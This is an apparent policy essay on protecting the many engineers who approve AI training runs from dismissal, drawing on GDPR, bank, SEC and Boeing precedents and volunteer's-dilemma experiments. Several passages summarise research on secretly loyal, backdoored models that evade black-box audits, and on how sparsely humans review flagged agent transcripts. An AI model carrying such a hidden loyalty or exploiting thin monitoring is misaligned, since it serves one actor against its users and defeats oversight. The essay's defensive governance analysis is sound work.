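# Protecting many AI training-run approvers from dismissal, instead of one oversight head

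## Who approves AI training runs, and why their jobs matter

Removal protection is a rule that limits who can dismiss an employee or take them off a role, when, and on what grounds. Law and company practice usually give it to one named officer whose work is likely to displease the people who pay for it. For example, a firm may not fire its data protection officer for checking how it handles personal data. In companies that build advanced AI models, the comparable check may be spread across many people. Many engineers, data specialists and reviewers agree to separate steps before a model is ready, and the company's leaders could dismiss any of them for refusing one.

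Approvers are employees whose consent the company requires before a training run, or a change to one, goes ahead. The requester is the person or team that asks for this consent, and may be the company's leadership. A veto is a refusal that is enough by itself to stop the run. It is formally a strong power, but an approver who expects to be dismissed for using it has good reason not to, and could use it only once.

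### Three kinds of approval

A training run is the long computation that turns a large amount of data into a working AI model. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software feeds it data, measures how far its output is from the wanted output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This process repeats for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, either with example conversations (fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system gives the model's answers a rating, called the reward, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.

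Most approvals in a training run are for routine changes to code or data. An engineer repairs a data filter, adds a batch of documents or alters how the chips share the work, and a second engineer reviews and approves the change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described non-binding plans for this kind of control in an October 2024 entry on the web page where it logs changes to its safety policy. The plans, meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, included mandatory code review and multi-party authorization, which requires more than one person to agree before anyone gets privileged access to the weights. A reviewer who reads code to prevent theft can also see what else the code does.

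Some changes alter what the training rewards or which values it is meant to instill. These changes can be tiny in engineering terms, such as a new line in the scoring system's instructions or a few thousand example conversations, but they affect everyone who later uses the model. They therefore need their own category, even where a company's tools treat them as ordinary changes to code or data.

Go/no-go decisions are decisions to start, continue or stop a major training run or deployment (the release of a model for use inside or outside the company). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an example from August 2026, when the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tested its safeguards.

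No laboratory is known to publish how many people hold each kind of approval, so the numbers here are inferences. One or two executives are formally responsible for go/no-go decisions, or perhaps a dozen people once board members have a say. Where code review is mandatory, a large share of the engineers review each other's work, which suggests hundreds of reviewers at a big laboratory. Changes to rewards and values probably fall to a few specialist teams, so some tens of people, but that figure is a guess. The differences in scale matter more than the exact numbers, because a company can negotiate special employment terms with two executives but not with several hundred engineers.

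### What leaders would need in order to plant a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI model, to advance one actor's interests. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model in this way: insiders, foreign states, terrorist groups and AI agents that have gone wrong. It also reports that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, which gives a sense of what an attacker could gain. Approvers' jobs matter because the insiders can include the company's own leaders. A chief executive controls the computers, sets the priorities and makes requests that carry the authority of the office. But a chief executive cannot easily train a loyalty into a model alone as long as people still carry out or check the work.

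So the change goes through only if every approver whose signature it needs signs willingly, fails to notice what it does, or is removed. A compliant approver will sign whatever leadership wants out of loyalty, fear or hope of reward. The requester has an advantage in disguising a change because the requester also writes its description. For example, a set of conversations that gives the model a new master can be submitted as an ordinary data update and never reach the people who examine rewards and values. Dismissal removes an approver, but so does a transfer, a reorganization that abolishes the role, or an edit to the list of required signatures.

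Removal protection addresses only some of these problems. It blocks dismissal and reduces the fear that makes people sign. It has no effect on an approver who signs out of personal loyalty, for a bonus, or without understanding the change. A company could guarantee every reviewer a job for life and still end up with a secretly loyal model, and a protected approver may even be the one who makes it loyal.

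Narrow secret loyalties are feasible today and hard to detect from the outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage users toward extreme acts such as political violence when those acts would help one particular politician, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, at most 2.5% of those that lacked the right conditions, and at most 1% of those that featured a different politician. Five techniques for questioning the models from the outside found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model served, and even then the most successful technique worked in 17% of tries on one model and fewer on the others. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did identify poisoned examples,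 even when they made up only about 3% of the data, but it became less precise as their share fell. The models were small (32 billion parameters at most), and their loyalty was narrow. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for a more sophisticated loyalty, in which a model schemes on someone's behalf in many kinds of situations without any trigger. They expect that models may acquire both in the near future, and they consider every existing family of defenses underdeveloped.

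The check that worked requires access to the training data, which outside auditors seldom have. The people best placed to run it are those who approve data changes before training starts, and they are among the most junior approvers. The executives who decide whether to release the finished model see test results, and a narrow loyalty of the kind that Lamerton and Roger built would probably leave no trace in those. Protecting only the top safety officer would leave unprotected the people most likely to detect such a loyalty.

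### Removal protection and its four usual forms

Suppose an engineer refuses to approve a batch of training conversations because she cannot establish where they came from. A month later her manager dismisses her, citing poor performance.

Employment in the United States is at will by default, so an employer may fire someone at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. Statutes forbid some reasons, such as race or, under laws like California's SB 53, certain kinds of safety reporting. But an engineer without the protection of such a statute or a contract can lose her job for refusing to approve a training run.

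A for-cause standard allows dismissal only for listed reasons, such as misconduct, that the employer must show. A manager who alleged poor performance would need evidence of it, which a tribunal or arbitrator could examine. The strength of this protection depends heavily on which reasons are listed. If restructuring is one of them, a determined employer will restructure to remove an approver.

Another form of protection requires a higher or outside body, such as the board, a regulator or a court, to consent before an engineer is dismissed. The manager has to make the case while the engineer is still in her post and can still refuse to approve a run. This timing is the main advantage, because a training run can finish in weeks, before a lawsuit over the dismissal could be resolved. The protection is weaker if the body isn't independent, since a board whose members owe their seats to the chief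 executive would do little more than delay the dismissal.

Normally, an employee who claims retaliation has to prove that she was dismissed for her refusal, although most of the evidence about motive is in her employer's messages and files. Under a shifted burden of proof, she has to show only that she refused and that the dismissal followed in circumstances that suggest a link. The employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This asks less of the employer than a for-cause standard does, because its reason for dismissing her does not have to be a good one.

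Reinstatement means the tribunal gives the engineer her job back instead of money. Compensation for one engineer is a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the prospect of paying it may not deter anyone from dismissing her. The company would be less comfortable taking her back. But she returns only after she wins her case, long after the run she objected to has ended.

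Lawmakers and companies can combine these forms, and the weaknesses just described suggest they should. None of the four by itself covers retaliation short of dismissal, such as poor ratings, lost pay or exclusion from meetings, so drafters have to add protection against it separately.

### What the laboratories' own rules provide

The leading laboratories have published who decides on major steps, and it is a very small group. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them. Colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans go ahead.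 They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance) after the decision. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the single protected officer in other industries. The company's policy commits it to keeping the post, and changes to the policy need the board's approval, so the chief executive cannot abolish the post alone. But the policy does not protect the person in the post, because it sets no limits on who may replace them or on what grounds.

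OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) concentrates authority further at the top. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each deployment within the framework's scope and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so it can remove a member whose advice it dislikes by letting the term expire, without a dismissal. The framework applies this process to deployment decisions and does not mention training runs, although it requires safeguards during development for models at its highest level of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union,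 refers back to the same rules for deployment. It adds multi-party approval as one of the controls on access to model weights, but again does not cover the approvers' terms of employment.

These two companies are fairly typical in keeping such decisions at the top. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a November report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. It concludes from public sources that consequential go/no-go decisions remain with senior people: responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees.

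No laboratory is known to protect its rank-and-file approvers from removal, but the published rules do protect people who report concerns. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of its policy, promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and sends any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. It also shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so a fairly large group can see what the two decision-makers saw. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework through an internal procedure.

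These commitments are worthwhile, but refusing to sign is different from reporting a breach. The engineer turned down the batch of conversations because she was not satisfied with it, and she did not allege that anybody had broken a rule. If the rules leave the final decision to the chief executive, a request the chief executive has approved may not breach any rule, which would leave her with nothing to report. Her refusal is therefore not protected as reporting, though it is not ordinary insubordination either.

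### A changing number of human approvers

All of this assumes that people do the approving, an assumption that is weakening as laboratories give much of the work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between handing over work, review and decisions. Laboratories have gone furthest in handing over work. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Agents also generate and filter training data and supply the reward signal in post-training, so they help make the changes through which a secret loyalty would enter.

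Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week, so people read at most about one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that monitors escalate between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' internal coding sessions for review.

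These numbers are single readings that the companies supplied voluntarily, and the Anthropic figure covers only its most-used internal platform. They measure the monitoring of agents' day-today work, not the approval of training runs, and without earlier readings they cannot show a decline. The case that the human share is shrinking rests on the growth in what agents do. Anthropic rates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise and approve the result. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Unless the number of human reviewers grows at a similar pace, which seems unlikely, each reviewer will cover a smaller and smaller share of the work.

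People who still give approvals may also be exercising less judgment than they appear to. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were covertly told to favor one option, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting flaws for them to find. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors, so there is no measurement of how often a reviewer at a lab would notice a planted loyalty.

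If routine review passes to AI agents and people keep only a short list of reserved decisions, there will be fewer human approvers. Protecting them all will be easier, but losing any one of them will do more damage. Leadership that can have agents do the approving also no longer needs to dismiss anyone. It can change an agent's instructions or switch to another model, and rules protecting employees' jobs won't prevent that. Anthropic has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of the research, but it has not yet said which. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies themselves expect agents to be developing their successors without human involvement at some point in 2027 or 2028. A protection tied to today's job titles could therefore be out of date before its first dispute. It would last longer if it covered whoever has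 the task of giving or refusing consent at the time.

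## How protection works for one officer, and what changes with many

Most existing legal protection against removal covers posts that one person holds at a time. One example is the data protection officer under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), who checks how an organization handles personal data. Another is a bank's head of risk management under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, who checks how much risk the bank takes on. A third is the chief compliance officer under Rule 15Fk-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who checks that a security-based swap dealer, a firm that trades contracts tied to particular shares, bonds or loans, obeys securities law.

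| Officer | Who can remove the officer | On what grounds | With whose consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection officer (GDPR) | The employer | Any, except the officer's performance of the role's tasks | Nobody's |
| Data protection officer (German law) | The employer | Only just cause, serious enough for dismissal without notice | Nobody's, but a dismissal without just cause is void |
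| Head of risk management (EU banks) | The bank's management | The directive lists none | The supervisory side of the board, in advance |
| Chief compliance officer (US security-based swap dealers) | The dealer | The rule lists none | A majority of the board |

### Limits on the grounds for dismissal

Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids an organization from dismissing or penalizing its data protection officer for performing their tasks. The organization also may not instruct the officer on how to perform those tasks, and the officer reports directly to top management. The ban on penalties is useful because it covers retaliation short of dismissal. But the protection depends on the employer's motive, so an employer with an unrelated reason can dismiss the officer without anyone's approval.

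German law protects the data protection officer whatever the employer's motive. An employer legally obliged to have one can dismiss that person only for just cause, meaning facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the employer to wait out the notice period. The employer has to act within two weeks of learning those facts. The just-cause requirement still applies for a year after the officer leaves the role. This is an example of tail protection, which continues for a set time after a person stops doing the protected work.

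The difference between the two standards mattered in *Leistritz* (2022), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Leistritz, a German company, appointed a woman head of legal affairs in January 2018 and data protection officer two weeks later. In July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource both jobs in a restructuring. The lower German courts held that a restructuring did not count as just cause. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed a national rule this strict. The German court explained that the company would have to win if EU law did not allow the rule, so her job depended on the German rule rather than on the GDPR's own ban.

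The CJEU accepted the German rule on condition that it did not undermine the aims of the GDPR. A country may not, for example, make it impossible to dismiss an officer who no longer has the professional qualities for the work. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* reports that in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the court again allowed national law to require just cause for removing an officer, even when the removal is unrelated to the officer's tasks.

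### Limits on who must consent

EU banking law controls who must approve a removal but does not limit the grounds for it. Under the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2024 to amend the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its heads of risk management, compliance or internal audit without prior approval from its management body "in its supervisory function", which means the board members who oversee the executives. Because those members can agree to a removal for any reason, the protection is only as good as their independence. *CRD6* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that supervisors can no longer authorize one person to be both chair and chief executive of a bank, which should help.

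Rule 15Fk-1, *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers* (in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a majority of the board to approve both the officer's removal and the officer's pay. If the rule covered only removal, a chief executive who could not get the votes to dismiss an officer could cut the officer's salary until the officer left.

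The rule does not require a board vote to appoint the officer, so a chief executive can wait for an independent-minded officer to retire and then appoint a compliant one, whom the rule then protects. The SEC's parallel rule for firms that store data on these swaps, in the eCFR's *Chief compliance officer of security-based swap data repository*, avoids this by requiring a board majority for the appointment too.

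### Forty engineers who approve part-time

Each of these rules covers one known person with a distinct job. That person's dismissal is easy to notice, and protecting them places little burden on the employer. Suppose instead that forty engineers at an AI company each spend two hours a week approving changes to training runs. For the other 38 hours they write code and run experiments for managers who want those runs to finish.

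A single officer is easy to identify. A swap dealer has to name its compliance officer on its registration form, and EU banks have to keep what Clifford Chance calls responsibilities maps, which cover senior managers and the holders of key functions. A register could also list forty approvers, and the software that records approvals could produce it automatically. But the names change. Depending on how the company chooses approvers for each run, an engineer might serve for a few weeks, and a manager could wait until she was off the register to dismiss her. Continuing protection after the role ends, as Germany does, would prevent that but increase the number of protected people. If all forty approvers changed every year and protection lasted one more year, eighty people would be protected at any time.

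The lack of a distinct job causes more trouble. Almost everything in a full-time officer's personnel file concerns the protected work, so an employer that alleges poor performance is usually criticizing that work, and a court has good reason to suspect the allegation. Approving takes only 5% of the engineer's week, so her manager can look for a reason to dismiss her in the other 95%, and will often find a genuine one, since most people have missed a deadline. A court would then have to decide whether the company would have dismissed her for the missed deadline if she had never refused a request.

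An approver's refusals may also have caused her poor performance. An engineer who examines training data carefully has less time for her own project, and one who blocks a colleague's change may get a reputation for being slow or difficult. At her annual review, complaints about this can look like separate evidence against her. Boeing's designees, employees who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, also answer to a company with an interest in the result.

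The timing of a dismissal, often the best evidence of motive, also becomes less informative. If each engineer reviews five requests a week and refuses one in twenty, she refuses about one a month. Nearly every dismissal of an approver will then closely follow a refusal, even when the two are unrelated. A law that shifted the burden of proof to the employer whenever a dismissal followed a refusal would shift it in almost every case. A narrower rule could apply only to refusals that stopped a run or that the requester had contested.

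Part-time work also gives an employer a respectable reason to remove someone. L&E Global's *Germany* describes two disputes in which employers argued that a data protection officer's other role created a conflict of interest. In one case the role was his regular job, and in the other it was chair of the works council, which represents employees. Most engineers who approve training runs also help to build models, so a company could make this argument against nearly any of them. EU banking law partly addresses the problem by allowing a smaller bank to give responsibility for risk or compliance to a senior person with other tasks, provided that there is no conflict of interest and the person has enough time. An AI company could check for conflicts before it appoints an approver, and agree not to remove the approver over a conflict it already knew about.

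A manager may not need to dismiss the engineer, and can instead take her off the list of approvers without changing her job or salary. A data protection officer who loses the role also loses status and perhaps a career, and will probably complain, but an engineer who regards reviewing as a chore might be pleased. Any protection that relies on a complaint from the person removed would fail here, so removal from the list would need someone else's consent.

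Dismissals also attract less notice in a large group. If a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, it would dismiss a single officer about once in twenty years, and any such dismissal would invite questions. Among forty engineers, it would dismiss two a year. A leader who wanted to get rid of one engineer could make her one of the two. People outside the company would have no reason to ask about it, although the other 39 engineers would probably guess why she had gone and become more cautious.

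With forty reviewers, there would be about two removal cases a year, and the board could still manage a vote on each. But the directors would not know the engineers and would have to rely on files the managers wrote. With four hundred reviewers, there would be twenty cases a year, and the vote would probably become a formality.

Protecting one officer costs the company little. At worst, it pays one salary for longer than it wants to. Even so, according to the CJEU, some German legal writers objected to their country's rule because it creates economic pressure to keep an officer long-term once appointed. If the company had to protect forty engineers, it would lose much of its freedom to manage a whole department.

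### The volunteer's dilemma

When several approvers notice the same flaw, each can hope that someone else will veto the run and take the consequences, which a lone officer cannot do. Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma, and Andreas Diekmann analyzed it in 1985.

Suppose N approvers all see the flaw. If at least one vetoes, everyone gains b, including those who said nothing. Each person who vetoes also bears a loss c, such as the risk of losing her job. If nobody vetoes, everyone gets zero.

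An approver who vetoes is sure to end up with b − c. One who stays silent gets b if any of the other N − 1 approvers vetoes, and otherwise nothing. Let p be the probability that each approver vetoes. The chance that all the others stay silent is then (1 − p)^(N−1). In the symmetric equilibrium everyone uses the same p and nobody can do better by changing it. For that to hold, vetoing and staying silent must be worth the same:

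b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Therefore (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so the chance that all N approvers stay silent is (1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Approvers who see the flaw | Each vetoes, c/b = 0.5 | Nobody vetoes, c/b = 0.5 | Each vetoes, c/b = 0.1 | Nobody vetoes, c/b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 23% | 8% |
| 40 | 2% | 49% | 6% | 9% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody vetoes rises toward c/b but never exceeds it. So if protection cuts an approver's loss from vetoing (c) from half the benefit (b) to a tenth of it, the chance that a flaw goes through in a very large group falls from almost 50% to less than 10%. A single approver always vetoes in this model as long as c is less than b, because there is nobody else to wait for.

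If c is greater than b, nobody vetoes, whatever the size of the group. This may well be true of an unprotected engineer, because she alone would bear the loss of her job, while other people would get most of the benefit of stopping a secretly loyal model. If so, protection would make the most difference at the point where it brought c below b.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all the approvers notice the flaw, have the same payoffs, and know this about each other. It also assumes that they decide once, at the same time and without talking, and care only about their own payoffs. N counts only the people who can veto a particular change, so it may be two even in a company with forty approvers.

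In the simplest of the other equilibria, one particular approver vetoes and the rest stay silent, so the flaw never gets through. To reach such an outcome, the approvers must know whose turn it is to veto, and a company could tell them by naming a lead reviewer for every change. The lead would then bear all the personal risk of a veto and would need the strongest protection.

### What the experiments found

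Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But the share of groups without any volunteer fell as the groups grew, whereas the theory predicts a rise.

The experiment used groups of 2 to 12 people and a cost equal to a quarter of the benefit. *Application*, a statistics chapter that reanalyzes the data, fits a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Its estimated rate of volunteering falls from 67% in groups of two to 20% in groups of twelve. These rates imply that nobody volunteers in about 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve, whereas the standard theory predicts 6% and 22%. Random behavior explains much of the gap, because each person's small chance of volunteering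 by mistake adds up in a large group.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested larger groups. Its 648 participants each made a single decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The share of people who volunteered ranged from 11% to 31% and did not fall steadily as groups grew. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although only four of those groups had more than 15 members. Among the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. In larger groups, the cost made no statistically significant difference to how often people volunteered. That result counts somewhat against the claim that approvers will veto more often if a veto harms them less. However, both costs were at least half of the benefit, so the experiment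 did not test a reduction as large as the one from 0.5 to 0.1.

The closest evidence to an actual workplace comes from *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025). The researchers hired more than 2,000 people through an online labor market to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer to rate another batch. If anyone in the team agreed, every member got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% of workers agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in another experiment, where workers learned that the extra ratings had no use beyond the payment. Approvers who believe their work protects the public may therefore be less inclined to leave a veto to someone else.

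Hillenbrand and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to volunteer if they expected others to, the opposite of what the theory predicts. If approvers behave the same way, one unpunished veto could lead to more, and dismissing one approver could silence others who were never at risk themselves.

A group may still act too late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those groups the volunteer came forward only at the last moment. Approvers who waited like this could let a training run get close to completion before anyone objected.

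Together, the experiments give little reason to fear that adding approvers will by itself make a veto less likely. But the volunteers risked only a few euros or 15 minutes' work, and none risked angering a manager. They also knew that the group needed a volunteer. An engineer with a suspicious batch of data may be unsure whether anything is wrong with it, so she may persuade herself that a colleague would have spoken up if there were.

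### The case for protecting only the head

Given these difficulties, a company might prefer to protect one head of oversight very strongly and rely on that person to protect the staff. EU banking law works much like this. It requires a bank's risk, compliance and audit functions to be independent of senior management and able to warn the supervisory side of the board, but it protects only the heads of those functions from removal. The directive's definition, which Lawplayer reproduces, limits the heads to people "at the highest hierarchical level".

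A protected head can also protect the staff. If the head sets their ratings, pay and assignments, a research manager who dislikes a refusal has no direct way to punish it. An engineer can take her doubts to the head, who casts the veto and bears the consequences, so the volunteer's dilemma disappears. The head's motives are also easier to establish in court than those of forty part-timers. Because one identifiable person is responsible for the decision, nobody can claim afterwards to have relied on someone else.

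An oversight head cannot act on a problem she never hears about. Rule 15Fk-1 makes a compliance officer responsible for procedures to fix problems that the officer has identified, for example through internal reviews, audits or complaints. In an AI company, the problem may be in a few thousand training conversations among millions, and the head will never read them. Someone else has to notice them and be willing to report them. If each reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing a planted flaw, two reviewers have a 19% chance that at least one will notice it, and ten have a 65% chance. But an engineer whose manager can dismiss her for causing delay may decide not to look very hard.

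The head can also protect only the people who work for the head. The forty engineers in the example answer to research managers, who write their reviews and decide whether to keep them. A company could move the engineers into the oversight department and make approving their full-time job, which would give them the distinct role that makes single-officer protection workable. That seems realistic for the few dozen specialists who examine changes to rewards and values. It is much less realistic for hundreds of engineers who review each other's code, because they are useful reviewers partly due to working on that code every day.

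Protecting only the head also leaves the company with a single point of failure. If leadership appoints a compliant head, it doesn't need to dismiss anyone, and the new head can reassign or overrule every reviewer who objects. If the engineers have their own vetoes and protection, leadership has to persuade or remove every engineer whose consent the change requires.

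## Boeing's engineers who approve on the regulator's behalf

More than a thousand Boeing employees have the authority to approve parts of the company's aircraft, or to delay them by refusing. They act on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft as safe, but they and their managers work for Boeing. They resemble a large body of AI approvers more closely than any other group does. A US law has specifically prohibited interference with these employees' work since 2020.

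### How the FAA delegates its approvals

US aviation law has allowed this kind of delegation since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded its system for delegating to whole companies through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing has held one since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that Congress ordered, describes the arrangement. The company holds the authorization, but the decisions belong to the ODA unit, a defined group of its employees called unit members.

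Suppose a Boeing team wants to change the electronics on an airliner. The team analyzes the new design to show that it meets the safety regulations, and a unit member, often another engineer, checks the analysis. If it satisfies her, she approves it on the FAA's behalf. If it doesn't, she tells the team what else is needed, and the team must either do it or argue that it is unnecessary. Other unit members inspect finished aircraft and issue the airworthiness certificates that complete production. While a unit member makes these decisions, the law treats her as separate from Boeing and requires her to act independently of it, though for the rest of the week she is an ordinary employee.

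The FAA relies on this system because it has too few staff to review new aircraft alone. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that the FAA routinely delegates more than 90% of certification work on large aircraft to company units.

Boeing draws the unit members from its own staff and remains their employer. The law Congress passed in December 2020 also requires the FAA to approve each of them directly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The FAA can suspend or end the unit's authority, in whole or in part, at any time. But the FAA's rules on interference do not require Boeing to get consent before it dismisses a unit member, moves her or changes her pay. They provide only a warning that the FAA may investigate afterwards.

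Unit members answer to ODA administrators, who are also Boeing employees, and an FAA team oversees the whole unit. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's Seattle office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 unit members, or one for every 60. (Other counts of the unit range from about 1,000 to 1,400.) Boeing reorganized in 2021 to separate the unit's administration from the design engineers and business units. It also grouped the employees with the most certification work under supervisors who had regulatory experience. Some of the other unit members are probably in much the same position as an AI engineer who approves changes for two hours a week.

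### Surveys of pressure and fear

Boeing and the FAA have asked unit members several times whether the company interferes with their work.

| Year | Who asked | Who answered | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Boeing | Unit members | About a third had concerns about interference and the consequences of reporting it |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 unit members | 37.1% had concerns about retaliation; 40.1% had encountered or perceived interference |
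| 2021 | The FAA | 32 Boeing staff, from a unit of about 1,400 | About 35% raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, hired by Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 unit members | 24.1% had concerns about retaliation; 13.9% had encountered or perceived interference |

The 2016 survey took place while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an airliner whose flawed flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Two senior Boeing officials dismissed the concerns when congressional investigators later asked them about the survey, according to Stars and Stripes. The investigators concluded that the people who were supposed to monitor Boeing for the FAA had left the agency largely uninformed.

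Employees' comments in the FAA's interviews, held between May and July 2021, are more useful than the percentage. One employee described a culture in which unit members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp." Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* quotes another, who said that design engineers who wanted an approval "don't listen and keep pushing." The Senate Commerce Committee reproduces a complaint about meetings where Boeing's safety and airworthiness organization brought in an expert to tell a unit member that their position was flawed and that they could approve without involving the FAA. The unit member reported often having to resist this.

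But 35% of 32 people is only about eleven. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share in the whole unit could have been anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and nothing suggests that it did. In its letter to Boeing, the FAA itself treated the results as preliminary and proposed an anonymous survey of everyone in the unit.

The two larger surveys, which appear to show a clear improvement between 2019 and 2022, are not strictly comparable. Boeing ran the first itself, while an outside firm ran the second and worked with the FAA on the questions. Employees may answer their employer differently than they would an outsider, and a change of wording can move a result by several points. The 24.1% who worried about retaliation in 2022 had "expressed some concern around retaliation for reporting an interference issue," which could mean anything from slight unease to certainty. That figure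 is also about reporting, and the results Boeing released do not cover whether engineers expected punishment for refusing approval, which is what an AI company would want to know about its own approvers.

The people who did not respond could also account for the difference. Each survey covered about 1,000 unit members. Roughly 220 reported a fear of retaliation in 2019 and 170 in 2022, while about 400 did not respond in 2019 and 290 in 2022. Depending on the non-respondents' views, the true share was between 22% and 62% in 2019 and between 17% and 46% in 2022, so it could have risen. Both response rates were high for surveys of this kind, though. For fear to have risen, non-respondents must have been much less worried than respondents in 2019, much more worried in 2022, or some of both.

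In 2022, 49.4% of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and only 5.6% thought it was getting worse. This is better evidence of improvement than a comparison of two surveys, because respondents judged the change themselves, but it leaves out anyone who had already left Boeing in frustration.

If the surveys are even roughly right, the share who reported interference dropped by about two thirds, while the share who feared retaliation dropped by only about one third. By 2022, noticeably more people feared retaliation than had met any interference. This is plausible, because an employee can remember for years what happened to a colleague. If an AI company introduced removal protection after its leaders had dismissed an approver, the other approvers would probably not trust the protection immediately.

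### The law against interference

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. One of its provisions, 49 U.S.C. 44742, prohibits makers of large aircraft from interfering with their unit members. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference with ODA Unit Members* (2022) explains the definition of interference and extends the policy to every company with an ODA.

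Interference includes any act that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence or prejudice a unit member's decisions. It also includes giving the member other duties that conflict with the FAA work, whatever the company's intention. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that GE had made him responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for preparing the same engines to pass. Most AI approvers would also help build models, so they would have a milder version of this conflict.

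Reprisal is a form of interference. The FAA's examples are changes to someone's employment status, pay, duties, work location or retention status because they reported interference or considered reporting it. This goes well beyond a ban on dismissal, and it applies even if a manager retaliates before the person has complained.

Unit members who experience interference, and colleagues who witness it, can report it inside Boeing or directly to the FAA. Boeing has to tell the FAA within two business days, and one of the unit's own administrators then investigates. The company must also survey every unit member anonymously once a year about unreported interference. It may not stop unit members from talking to the FAA. According to Boeing, the FAA has assigned each unit member a named contact at the agency.

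The main weakness is that the company investigates itself. Under the 2022 notice, the FAA team that oversees the company checked any finding that no interference had occurred. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2023) also requires an Interference Review Team inside the agency to agree before the FAA accepts or rejects a company's report. This reduces the risk that an oversight team accepts a weak explanation from a company it deals with all the time.

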